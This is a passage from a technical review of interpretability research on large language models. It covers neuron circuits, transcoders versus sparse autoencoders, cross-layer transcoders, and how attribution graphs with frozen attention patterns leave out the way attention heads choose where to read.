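| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total grows 36-fold. The 7.8% share kept in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B excludes one expert that is active for every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. When inneratom-ai counted that expert's neurons, the share rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered it to 12%.

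These numbers are far higher than 200 because they reflect everything the model does at a token, while a circuit has to explain only one choice, such as "is" or "are". They may also be higher than necessary, because this test selects neurons by how strongly they activate, not by how much they affect the prediction. The selection method can make a large difference. When Shilov and colleagues built communities from activation strength alone, the communities covered 2.7% of prompts instead of 9.9%. The measurements show that whole predictions involve more neurons in larger models, but the circuit for a particular behaviour could still stay the same size.

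### Why most prompts remain unexplained

The communities explain nothing on about 90% of prompts. Either the method misses the relevant small groups of neurons on these prompts, or the model uses too many neurons for any small group to be enough.

The method probably misses some. It covers only the last position, so it can't find a mechanism in which some neurons read the numbers in "2+5=" where they occur and others add them at the end. At each setting, it also assigns every neuron to a single community, even if the neuron serves several functions. It records only five neurons per layer for each prompt, while the addition mechanism has 28 in one layer. On sums, even the 40 highest-scoring neurons of that layer include only 17 of the 28. Relevance patching might do better, but Shilov and colleagues did not include it among the eight scoring methods they compared.

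The third test also excludes from the start any prompt whose prediction hardly changes when all the neurons in a community's layers are turned off. On such a prompt, the community can't count as an explanation, however well it describes what those layers do.

Other evidence suggests that more searching of the same kind would not help much. Using ten million prompts instead of one million raised coverage only from 9.9% to 10.3%, although the two runs used different test prompts. Allowing communities of up to 128 neurons instead of 16 raised it from 6.7% to 10.3%, a modest gain for an eightfold increase in maximum size. The last two layers were left out because they had so many important neurons, even on single prompts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of them represent concepts related to the fact. Knowledge of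 this kind may therefore be interpretable even when it is spread across many neurons.

Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by sampling the unexplained prompts and searching, across all positions and layers, for the smallest set of neurons sufficient for each prediction. If the sets are small and overlap, the method has missed reusable groups. If they are small but differ from prompt to prompt, the model uses few neurons at a time but combines them in too many ways for a list of communities to capture. If they contain thousands of neurons, these predictions have no small circuit in the neuron basis.

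## Learned substitutes for feedforward layers in large models

When researchers cannot explain a layer through its own neurons, they can train a substitute with different units. On the testbed model, transcoders recovered the real neurons better than SAEs did. Large models have no known units to test against, but indirect comparisons on models of up to two billion parameters mostly favour transcoders too. But on larger models, many of the transcoder features that perform best in tests are copies of the model's own neurons. This fits poorly with the view that those neurons are mixtures of simpler features.

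### Transcoders and SAEs beyond the testbed

Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to study transcoders in detail, though others had proposed them earlier. They trained transcoders on GPT-2 small (about 120 million parameters) and on Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They then put each transcoder in place of the layer it imitates and measured how much the model's loss rose. With similar numbers of active features, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs trained on the layer's output. The comparison may favour transcoders slightly, because the researchers chose a learning rate that suited transcoders and used it for the SAEs too.

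They also showed how to partly interpret a transcoder feature without example texts. Multiplying the direction a feature responds to by each token's embedding shows which tokens would activate the feature directly. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature seems to respond to Polish and similar surnames.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, extended the comparison to models of up to two billion parameters. Transcoder features were significantly more readable than SAE features trained on the same model and data. The results for prediction were less clear, since plain transcoders raised the loss of Pythia-160M more than SAEs did. The researchers therefore proposed a skip transcoder, which adds a linear function of the layer's input:

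$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}} f + W_{\text{skip}}\, x + b.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ can handle the nearly linear part of the layer's computation, so the features only have to account for the rest. For the models with one and two billion parameters, Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs only with transcoders that include this matrix, so their results don't show how plain transcoders would do at that size.

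According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Google's Gemma Scope project found transcoders strictly worse than SAEs on six layers of Gemma 2 2B. The review notes that tuning may confound such comparisons, because researchers may adjust the training recipe to suit their own method.

### Features that write to several layers

A transcoder usually imitates a single layer. If a model uses the same information in ten layers, ten transcoders may each learn their own version of the same feature. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced cross-layer transcoders to avoid this duplication. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output of layer $\ell$ is

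$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{\ell'},$$

where $f^{\ell'}$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. The activation function is JumpReLU, which sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold that each feature learns.

Cross-layer transcoders take a lot of memory and compute to train because each layer needs a separate output matrix for itself and for every later layer. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so it needs 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 output matrices. With 32,768 features per layer, these contain 89 billion numbers, about eleven times the model's own parameter count. Separate transcoders of the same width would need only 4.8 billion for their outputs. The memory and compute required may be one reason why *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) lists only four applications or extensions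 besides Anthropic's own work. The open software library *CLT-Forge* (2026) now makes training easier.

A cross-layer transcoder can replace all of a model's feedforward layers at once. Ameisen and colleagues built one with ten million features for an 18-layer model. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original answered correctly but with a probability below 0.8, so the match rate on ordinary text could be higher. Separate transcoders for each layer did worse, as did the model's own neurons when the researchers switched off the weakly active ones.

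A model that matches the original only half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so for each prompt the researchers record what the features fail to reproduce at each layer and position, and add it back as a constant called an error term. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed. They then build an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature, input token and error term contributed to later features and to the output.

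One graph shows how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate other features that promote the first letter of each word, and these lead to a feature that promotes "DAG". Even after researchers remove the less important parts, a graph often has hundreds of units and tens of thousands of connections.

With the error terms, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly, but this is not evidence that the features are good, because the error terms would make even random features fit. An error term also has no incoming connections, so the graph does not show where its contents come from. The replacement score measures how much of the graph's influence passes through features rather than error terms. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured it for published transcoders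 that imitate one layer each. In Gemma 3, the median score fell from 0.62 for the model with one billion parameters to 0.49 for the one with 27 billion. The transcoders had the same number of features per layer at every model size, so using more features in larger models might prevent the decline.

Dividing the active features better among the layers helps only a little. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B. With ten active features allowed per layer, the transcoder failed to explain 5–12% of the variance in the first few layers' outputs but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. They then pooled the features of all 36 layers and kept the 360 with the largest total contribution to the layers' outputs. With this change, the transcoder used on average about 14 features in layer 16 and fewer than one in the last layer.

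| Method | Active features per token | Variance missed | Features that never fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| Ten per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| 360 shared between layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |

Most of the improvement over JumpReLU comes from fixing the number of active features, and sharing features between layers adds half a percentage point. Even the best version leaves more than a quarter of the variance unexplained, compared with about 1% for the transcoder on the testbed model.

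### Shortcuts across layers

Cross-layer transcoders could also produce the correct outputs by a different computation from the model's. Suppose a neuron in layer 3 detects the name of a city, and a neuron in layer 10 reads this signal and promotes the name of the country. A cross-layer transcoder could produce both outputs with a single feature in layer 3. Training favors this shortcut because it uses one active feature instead of two, but the attribution graph would leave out the step in layer 10.

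Zhuo and colleagues cite Lange and colleagues' (2026) observation that features in early layers can write to all later layers with little extra penalty. Zhuo and colleagues' own transcoder fits this pattern, using 13.8 features in layer 3 even though that layer is easy to reproduce.

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied two open cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They found that the more of its output a feature sends to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in its own layer (correlations of −0.59 to −0.93). They regard this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not reflect the model's computation. But a feature that correctly combined neurons from several layers might also not resemble any single neuron.

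A direct test is to change a feature in the original model and see whether later features respond as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues report that they generally do, with some deviations. Switching off one feature at a time is less informative. In cross-layer transcoders for the same two models, *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that doing so had no effect for most features, and attributes the result to redundancy. The six neurons for "an" in Llama showed the same problem.

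### Features that match single neurons

Much of what transcoders learn is already present in the neurons of the layers they imitate. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the features of 13 published transcoders with those neurons, in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

For this comparison, each gated neuron counts as two units. When a neuron is strongly active, its activation is roughly $(g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)$, and a small change in $x$ has the most effect in the direction

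$$(u_i \cdot x)\, g_i + (g_i \cdot x)\, u_i.$$

If the two products are positive and about equally large, this direction is close to $u_i + g_i$. If $u_i \cdot x$ is negative instead, it is close to $u_i - g_i$. One unit therefore responds to $u_i + g_i$ and adds the value vector $v_i$, and the other responds to $u_i - g_i$ and subtracts $v_i$.

A transcoder feature matches a neuron if the direction it responds to and the direction it writes each have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the neuron's corresponding direction. Such matches do not arise by chance, since a random direction would have a similarity of only about 0.08 with the closest of the 20,480 units in each feedforward layer of Gemma 3 4B. The neuron's activation also predicts almost perfectly when the matching feature fires, although the feature fires only about a third as often as the neuron.

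The table shows averages over the second half of each Gemma 3 model's layers. Each transcoder has 262,144 features per layer.

| Model | Matching features, share of all features | Expected share with two per neuron | Matching features, share of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.6% | 5.3% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.2% | 7.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 10.7% | 11.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.7% | 16.4% | 55% |

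Matching features make up a larger share of all features in larger models because those models have more neurons to copy. They fire more than ten times as often as other features, so they make up about half of the features active at any moment. It is unclear whether their share of active features also grows with model size. It doesn't in the table, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that it rose with model size from 58% to 83% when they used a looser threshold of 0.6 and looked only at the layer two thirds of the way through each model.

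The share also varies between models, from 14% in Qwen 3 1.7B to 55% in Qwen 3 14B, with 34% in Llama 3.1 8B. It is usually lower in the first half of the layers, where it is 22% in Gemma 3 4B, for example.

These matches allow a rough version of the testbed's recovery test, with the model's own neurons as the features to recover. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders and SAEs with the same number of features, 64 of them active at once. About 5.4% of the transcoder's features matched a neuron, compared with 4.4% of the SAE's, even with a threshold of only 0.5 for the SAE. The transcoder's advantage seems to hold in a model with four billion parameters. But the two definitions of a match differ, because both directions of an SAE feature belong to the layer's output. The test also assumes that neurons are the right units.

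Some features from earlier case studies also turn out to be neurons. In Llama's addition mechanism, for instance, 63 of the 87 relevant features in one transcoder write in nearly the same direction as an addition neuron. Removing the contributions of these 63 lowered accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 75.2%, and removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of training. But the further drop from 75.2% to 30.6% suggests that the 24 matter once the 63 are gone, and they may serve as a backup.

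### Whether the other features are real

If a feature reflects something in the layer, training a second transcoder from a different random starting point should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski tried this on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Type of transcoder | Number of features | Features found in both runs | Share of these that match a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
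| TopK | 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| TopK | 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |
| JumpReLU | 262,000 | 67,000 | 19% at most |

Making the TopK transcoder about 30 times wider only doubles the number of features found in both runs. Most of these features match neurons, except at the greatest width. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only matching features correspond stably to something in the layer.

The JumpReLU results contradict this conclusion. At least 54,000 features appeared in both runs without matching a neuron, and most of the 13 published transcoders use JumpReLU. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge these features but don't explain them. The features may be real ones that the layer spreads over several neurons, or they could reflect regularities in the training text, which both runs would find whether or not the layer uses them.

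Many of the other TopK features may be largely accidental. After training, the median cosine similarity between the direction such a feature responds to and its random starting direction is still 0.48, compared with nearly zero for matching features. This makes readability scores hard to trust. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that, on Gemma 2 2B, SAE features constrained to stay close to random directions were almost as readable as normal ones.

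Two transcoders can imitate a layer about equally well with very different features, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show that the features are the right ones either. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started training from the directions of the neurons instead of random ones, the share of features that responded to roughly the same direction as a neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The transcoders missed a similar share of the variance, 19.5% with the random start and 20.9% with the neuron start.

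Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) avoid the problem of not knowing the correct answer by testing SAEs on large amounts of synthetic data in their benchmark, SynthSAEBench. But as Korznikov and colleagues point out, such benchmarks do not use natural language.

Another test is whether a transcoder's features respond to changes in the input as the layer does, since a transcoder can match the layer's output but compute it differently. Suppose a layer doubles its first input and ignores its second, so that it maps (1, 1) to (2, 0). A transcoder that doubles the second input and writes the result to the first output also gives (2, 0). But if the first input rises to 1.1, the layer's first output rises to 2.2 while the transcoder's stays at 2.

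The Jacobian is a table of all such responses, with one entry for each pair of an input and an output coordinate. In the example, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine similarity between the two tables, each treated as one long vector, is 0, so the transcoder has no Jacobian alignment with the layer. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found an alignment of about 0.3 for the whole transcoder. The features that match neurons reach about 0.3 without the others, which together reach only about 0.05. In the later layers of several Gemma models, keeping the most active neurons scored 0.1–0.2 higher than using a transcoder with the same number of active features.

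This is the strongest evidence against the other features, because it concerns the layer's computation and not just its output. But the test covers only very small changes, whereas a feature may matter mainly because it switches on or off. The layer's Jacobian is also a sum with one term per neuron, so a feature that copies a neuron will necessarily match part of it. And if a layer represents many features with few neurons, its responses to small changes may contain a lot of interference, so even a real feature could score low.

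### Using the most active neurons instead

If transcoders mostly copy neurons, researchers may not need them. Shabalin and Piotrowski built replacement models that use only the most active neurons, typically 32 to 128 per layer at each token. Without further training, these models performed badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the error was larger than if each layer had always produced its average output.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a linear map at each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. In several models, predictions diverged less from the original model's with this correction than with transcoders, even though the neurons reproduced the layers' outputs much less accurately than transcoders did. They conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

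The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the correction was trained partly to reduce this same divergence, while transcoders normally learn only to reproduce each layer's output. A fairer test would give the transcoders the same correction. In attribution graphs, where no correction applies, the Gemma 3 transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at practical numbers of active units.

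Neurons also did well at detecting concepts. For each of 113 tasks, such as recognising the sentiment of a text or the language of some code, Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the most useful single neuron and the most useful single transcoder feature, and measured how well each separated the two classes (1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Neurons had a higher average score than transcoder features in all eight models. They scored 0.856 against 0.845 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.851 against 0.780 in Gemma 2 2B.

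Transcoder features were clearly better than neurons at recognising common word pairs, such as "social security". For 75.6% of 1,500 pairs, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature in the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B contained the pair. The same was true of the best neuron for almost none of the pairs. The advantage depends heavily on training, since two kinds of transcoder for Qwen 3 4B reached only 21.7% and 2.6%. It is also unclear whether the model itself treats "social security" as a unit, or whether the feature merely helps to reconstruct the layer's output.

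### The conflict with the testbed

When Korznikov and colleagues compressed a sparse layer of the testbed model into a dense one, each dense neuron became a mixture of many sparse ones. If the neurons of large models are similar mixtures, a good transcoder should learn features that differ from every neuron. But in the later layers of large models, transcoders keep learning features that match individual dense neurons.

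One explanation is that such mixtures arise when a narrow layer has to copy a wide one, but not in ordinary training. This fits Cammarata's view, and it would mean that transcoders recover a model's real units in both cases.

In another experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained dense layers of different widths to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. A copy with the same number of neurons reproduced 72.6% of the original neurons. A copy with an eighth as many, the same ratio as in the testbed experiment, reproduced only 0.9%, yet it accounted for 85% of the variance in the layer's output. So copying a layer into a narrower one hides its units in a large model too, but this doesn't show whether Gemma's own neurons arose from a similar compression.

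The other explanation is that the neurons are mixtures of features that transcoders fail to separate. A dense neuron is easy to learn because it fires often and copying it immediately reduces the error. A rare feature spread over 20 neurons is much harder to learn. If so, the matches would show what transcoders learn most easily, not what the layer represents.

Some evidence suggests that real features are spread over several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 respond. One fires for both "red" and "transparent", another for colour words in general, and the third for words that sound like "red" or "ted". One transcoder has two features that respond only to "red", and their output directions are approximately sums of a few neurons' value vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that the neurons are polysemantic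 and that transcoders can resolve this.

The two explanations could each be true of different layers. Matches are rarer in the early layers, where transcoders are also much better than neurons at recognising word pairs. The testbed experiment covered only the middle layer of a five-layer model.

An experiment on the testbed model could distinguish the two explanations. Researchers know the 8,192 sparse neurons behind its compressed layer. They could train transcoders with the same number of features on that layer, using both TopK and JumpReLU and several random seeds, then compare the learned features with the dense and sparse neurons.

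If the features matched the dense neurons, transcoders would be copying units known to be mixtures, and the matches in Gemma would be weak evidence on whether its neurons are mixtures too. If the features matched the sparse neurons, transcoders could undo the compression. The many copies of neurons in Gemma would then be good evidence that its later layers are not compressed in this way.

The experiment would also test the Jacobian measure, because researchers could compute how well the sparse neurons align with the compressed layer. If these known units scored as low as 0.05, a low score in Gemma would not count against a feature. Korznikov and colleagues have released their models and code, so the experiment would take little work. It should include a gated version of the compressed layer, because Gemma's neurons are gated and the testbed's are not.

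### Planning in models of different sizes

Transcoders can be useful even if their features are not the model's real units. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* to compare five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They asked whether a model plans a later word and chooses the words before it to fit. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" because the next word will be "accountant".

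All five models usually chose "a" when it was correct, but only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always chose "a". Lack of knowledge does not fully explain these failures. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the smaller models could work out that one dog remained but still wrote "are".

The attribution graphs of the largest model contain features for "accountant", which activate other features that promote "an". When Hanna and Ameisen set these planning features to zero in cases a model got right, the probability of "an" fell. Multiplying the features by five in cases a model got wrong raised the probability, but multiplying random features did not. The effects were much weaker with all other features held fixed, so the "accountant" features work largely through later features.

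The models with four and eight billion parameters also have planning features, but far fewer of them are active when the models fail. Strengthening these features often corrected the answer. So the mechanism appears in smaller models before it works reliably, which testing only the models' answers would not have revealed.

Planning over a longer distance was weaker. Hanna and Ameisen gave the models the first line of a rhyming couplet and changed the features for its rhyme. The larger models then used the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal success rate of about 60% for the largest. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to complete, so the models had not prepared the rest of the line for it.

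These interventions change the original model, so they show that the features' directions affect its output, whether or not the features are the units it actually uses. Comparing the number of planning features across model sizes is riskier, because a transcoder may miss some of them. For transcoders from the same series, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a median replacement score of 0.49 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.40 for the 14-billion-parameter model.

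They also found that about half of the features in the late layers of these two models' graphs match single neurons. Some planning features may therefore be neurons. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that tracing circuits with neurons alone could make models easier to compare, since it would not require training transcoders for each one.

Attribution graphs also miss a step in how the model rhymes the couplets. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end cause the model to attend to the end of the first line, where it gets the rhyme. The graphs cannot show this step because they hold attention patterns fixed, so Hanna and Ameisen had to confirm it with separate experiments.

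## What feedforward circuits leave out about attention

The step missing from the rhyming circuit is one example of a wider gap in studies of feedforward neurons and features. Most of these studies either let attention run normally while switching neurons off, or freeze each attention pattern at its values on the prompt. Freezing the patterns lets influence pass through a head but prevents any change in where the head attends. Neither approach explains why a head attends to one word and not another, which is the main thing to explain for some behaviours.

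### Letting attention run

When Korznikov and colleagues switch off neurons in the testbed model, the heads in later layers compute new attention patterns from the altered residual stream. The measured effect is realistic because it includes every consequence of losing the neuron, but it combines two kinds of influence. Suppose a neuron fires at "hungry" in the prompt about Jack. It may supply the information that a later head copies to the final "to", or it may be the reason the head attends to "hungry" at all. Switching it off lowers the probability of "eat" in both cases, so the score doesn't show which role the neuron plays.

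Shilov and colleagues also let attention run, but they switch off neurons only at the last position, so the keys and values at earlier positions stay the same. Their method therefore can't find neurons whose activity at an earlier word makes later positions attend to it.

Arora and colleagues test their circuits across all positions with attention running, but hold the neurons outside the circuit at their average activations. In sentences built from one template, the subject is always in the same place, so these averages may be enough to make the right head attend to it. If so, a circuit of 200 neurons can omit the neurons that help the head attend to the subject and still look complete.

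### Freezing attention patterns

An attribution graph requires a number for the influence of one feature on another. Let $s$ be a transcoder feature with activation $f_s$ that writes the direction $d_s$ (its decoder vector), and let $t$ be a later feature that responds to the direction $e_t$ (its encoder vector). Ameisen and colleagues define the edge between them as

$$E_{s \to t} = f_s \; d_s^{\top} J \, e_t.$$

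The matrix $J$, the frozen Jacobian, describes how a change in the residual stream at the position and layer of $s$ reaches the position and layer of $t$ with the attention patterns, the factors that rescale the residual stream, and the outputs of the feedforward layers in between held fixed. In a cross-layer transcoder, the edge is a sum of such terms, one for each layer that $s$ writes to before $t$.

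If a single head carries the influence from position $j$ to position $i$, and we ignore the rescaling, the edge is a product of three numbers:

$$E_{s \to t} = f_s \times A_{ij} \times \big( (W_O W_V d_s) \cdot e_t \big).$$

The last factor measures how well the copied content matches what $t$ responds to. With an activation of 2, an attention weight of 0.8 and a content match of 0.5, the edge weight is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. The graph shows that 0.8 passes from $s$ to $t$, but not what made the head read from position $j$.

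As an example of what this omits, suppose that the head can read from only two positions and gives position $j$ a weight of 0.8. The score for $j$ is then 1.39 higher than the score for the other position, because $e^{1.39} = 4$ and 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If a feature at the reading position contributes 3.58 to this difference through the query, removing the feature lowers the difference to −2.19 and the weight to 0.1.

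| Change | Actual input from $s$ to $t$ | Prediction of the frozen graph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Halve the activation of $s$, leaving its key unchanged | 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Switch off the query feature | 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the prediction is eight times too high. The graph attributes none of this input to the query feature, although 0.7 of the 0.8 depends on that feature. The graph also omits the change at the other position. Attention weights add up to one, so the weight there rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and that position's content reaches $t$ 4.5 times as strongly.

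An edge can also combine many heads. In a model with eight heads per layer, influence that crosses three attention layers can go through one of the heads or bypass them at each layer, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 routes, not counting the different positions it could visit. The edge adds up all these routes, so it doesn't show which heads were involved. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this matters. The model uses similar "banana" features when asked whether a banana is yellow and when asked whether it is red, but which heads carry them depends on whether the colour is right. Retraining a model to use fewer heads would reduce the number of routes. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), such retraining cut the number of heads needed to explain most of a GPT-2 model's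 behaviour on a copying task from 61 to 9.

### Why researchers freeze the patterns anyway

Freezing the attention patterns makes attribution exact for a given prompt. The total input to a feature then equals the sum of its incoming edges, provided the graph includes error terms. If the patterns could vary, exact attribution would need an extra rule for sharing credit. A query-key score is a product, so removing either the query or the key removes the whole score, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

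Freezing attention patterns also saves computation. A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, too many to test one at a time. With frozen patterns, relevance patching can estimate the importance of every neuron at once. *RelP* (2025) compared such estimates with the measured effects of exchanging activations between two prompts. For the outputs of feedforward layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for an older gradient method. The test used a single task and evaluated all the simplifications of relevance patching together, so it doesn't show how much error comes from freezing attention. The practice continues in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses the same rules as Arora and colleagues, including frozen patterns.

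Freezing attention patterns also lets researchers study what a head copies separately from where it reads. Elhage and colleagues explained both in their small attention-only models, while Hanna and Ameisen argue that explaining only what a head copies is often useful in practice. This approach works well when the patterns are not the interesting part of the computation, as when a model builds the acronym "DAG" from the first letters of three words. Even there, the graph gives the word "National" in the prompt almost no influence, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by affecting attention patterns.

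Freezing attention patterns does less damage if researchers later check their results with the patterns free to change. Arora and colleagues freeze the patterns only to rank the neurons, so their final test can reveal that neurons that direct attention are missing, unless the average activations make up for them. Ameisen and colleagues keep the patterns frozen even when they change features to test their graphs. Most of these tests agreed with the graphs, which is good evidence about what the attention heads carry, but the tests cannot show whether a feature works by changing an attention pattern.

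Freezing the rescaling factors may also make the model less faithful to the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the frozen model and in the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect the discrepancies grow because the frozen model no longer rescales the residual stream.

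### Behaviours that frozen graphs hide

Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases their graphs are essentially useless because they hold attention patterns fixed. One such case is simple copying, as when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from features at the first "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", so it shows only that the model repeated an earlier word. The explanation should be that an attention head read from the first "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, as an induction head does. Elhage and colleagues could show this in a two-layer model, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

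How a model chooses among options is harder to guess. The same model was asked when the Second World War ended and given the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. According to the graph, it answers "B" because of features at the "B" in the list of options. The same graph would fit any question whose answer is B, because it leaves out how the model connected the letter to 1945 and 1945 to the question. Further investigation found three features that are active on correct answers, and changing them affected the model's choice. Kamath and colleagues later confirmed that such features draw attention from the heads that retrieve the letter.

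A related problem is binding, which means keeping track of which property belongs to which thing. Take the prompt "Ann has a red cup and Ben has a blue cup. What colour is Ben's cup?" Features for both colours are present, and a head has to copy the right one. A frozen graph would show "blue" passing to the answer, but "Ben" might hardly appear, because its role is to direct the head. A 2025 review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues lists binding among the open questions about how models work. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, have since found parts of the query-key computation that handle binding, which supports the view that binding depends on where heads attend.

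According to the review, the gap had become common. Users of the public website Neuronpedia had by then generated more than 7,000 attribution graphs, but no one had used an open model to reproduce the extension that accounts for attention.

Neuron circuits have the same problem with copying. One community that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama has seven neurons in four layers between layers 23 and 27. In a text about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", these neurons help the model repeat the name. Without them, the model continues "should check the" with "location" instead of "Delta". Shilov and colleagues suggest that the neurons may work alongside induction heads, but they did not test this. The neurons could cause later heads to attend to the name, or they could amplify a name that earlier heads have already copied.

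Researchers could find out by switching off the seven neurons twice, once with attention free to change and once with all attention patterns frozen at their normal values. If the name disappears both times, the neurons act mainly on the content. If it disappears only when attention can change, they act by changing the attention patterns. The test needs only one more run per prompt, so it would be practical for thousands of communities and for the circuits of the testbed model.

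### Early attempts to join heads and neurons

Before attribution graphs were introduced, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how attention helps Chinchilla answer multiple-choice questions (*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, 2023). Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. They chose the task partly because smaller versions of the model fail at it. The versions with one and seven billion parameters picked the right letter in 25% and 26% of cases, about chance for four options, while the largest picked it in 68%.

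Lieberum and colleagues measured how much each head and each feedforward layer directly raised the logit of the correct letter compared with the average of the four letters. Thirty-two of the 5,120 heads and 13 of the 80 feedforward layers supplied 80% of the total positive effect. These included "correct letter" heads, which attend to the letter of the right option and copy it to the output. Their queries seem to represent a place in a list, such as "third item". This explanation is only partial, since it accounted for less of the heads' behaviour when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

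They also exchanged activations between questions with different answers, while letting the model recompute its attention patterns. One head in layer 24 then had a far larger effect than its direct contribution to the output suggested. This head carries information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct-letter heads use it in their queries. A graph with frozen attention patterns would omit this indirect effect.

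But Lieberum and colleagues treated each feedforward layer at each position as a single unit. They did not investigate these layers further, and recommend using single neurons or groups of neurons in future work. Their account of multiple choice therefore explains much of what the attention heads do but not what the feedforward layers contribute, which is the opposite of the gap in the graph for the war question.

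Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, connected attention heads to individual neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. They concentrated on next-token neurons, whose value vectors strongly promote one word, and collected the 20 texts that activated each neuron most. To measure how much each earlier head helped to activate the neuron, they took the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's key. They counted a head as active on a text if the result was more than two standard deviations above the average for all heads.

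Some attention heads activate a neuron only in certain contexts. In GPT-2 Large, one head activates the neuron for "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as". The neuron for "number" receives input from one head in phrases about rankings, like "peaked at number one", and from another in phrases like "passport number". So a single neuron can serve several uses of a word, and the heads that activate it help distinguish those uses.

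GPT-4 described when each head was active, then used the description to classify new texts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so most heads have no clear description. GPT-4 also failed to recognise heads that respond to repeated phrases, as induction heads do. Switching off a head lowered the probability of the neuron's word more on texts where the head was active, but the drop was small. Neo and colleagues suggest that other heads may do the same job or take over when one is missing.

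Their dot product resembles an edge in a frozen attribution graph, except that it starts from the head's whole output instead of a single feature. It has the same limitation, because the output already reflects the attention pattern. The descriptions summarise when a head helps activate a neuron but don't explain why the head attends to particular words.

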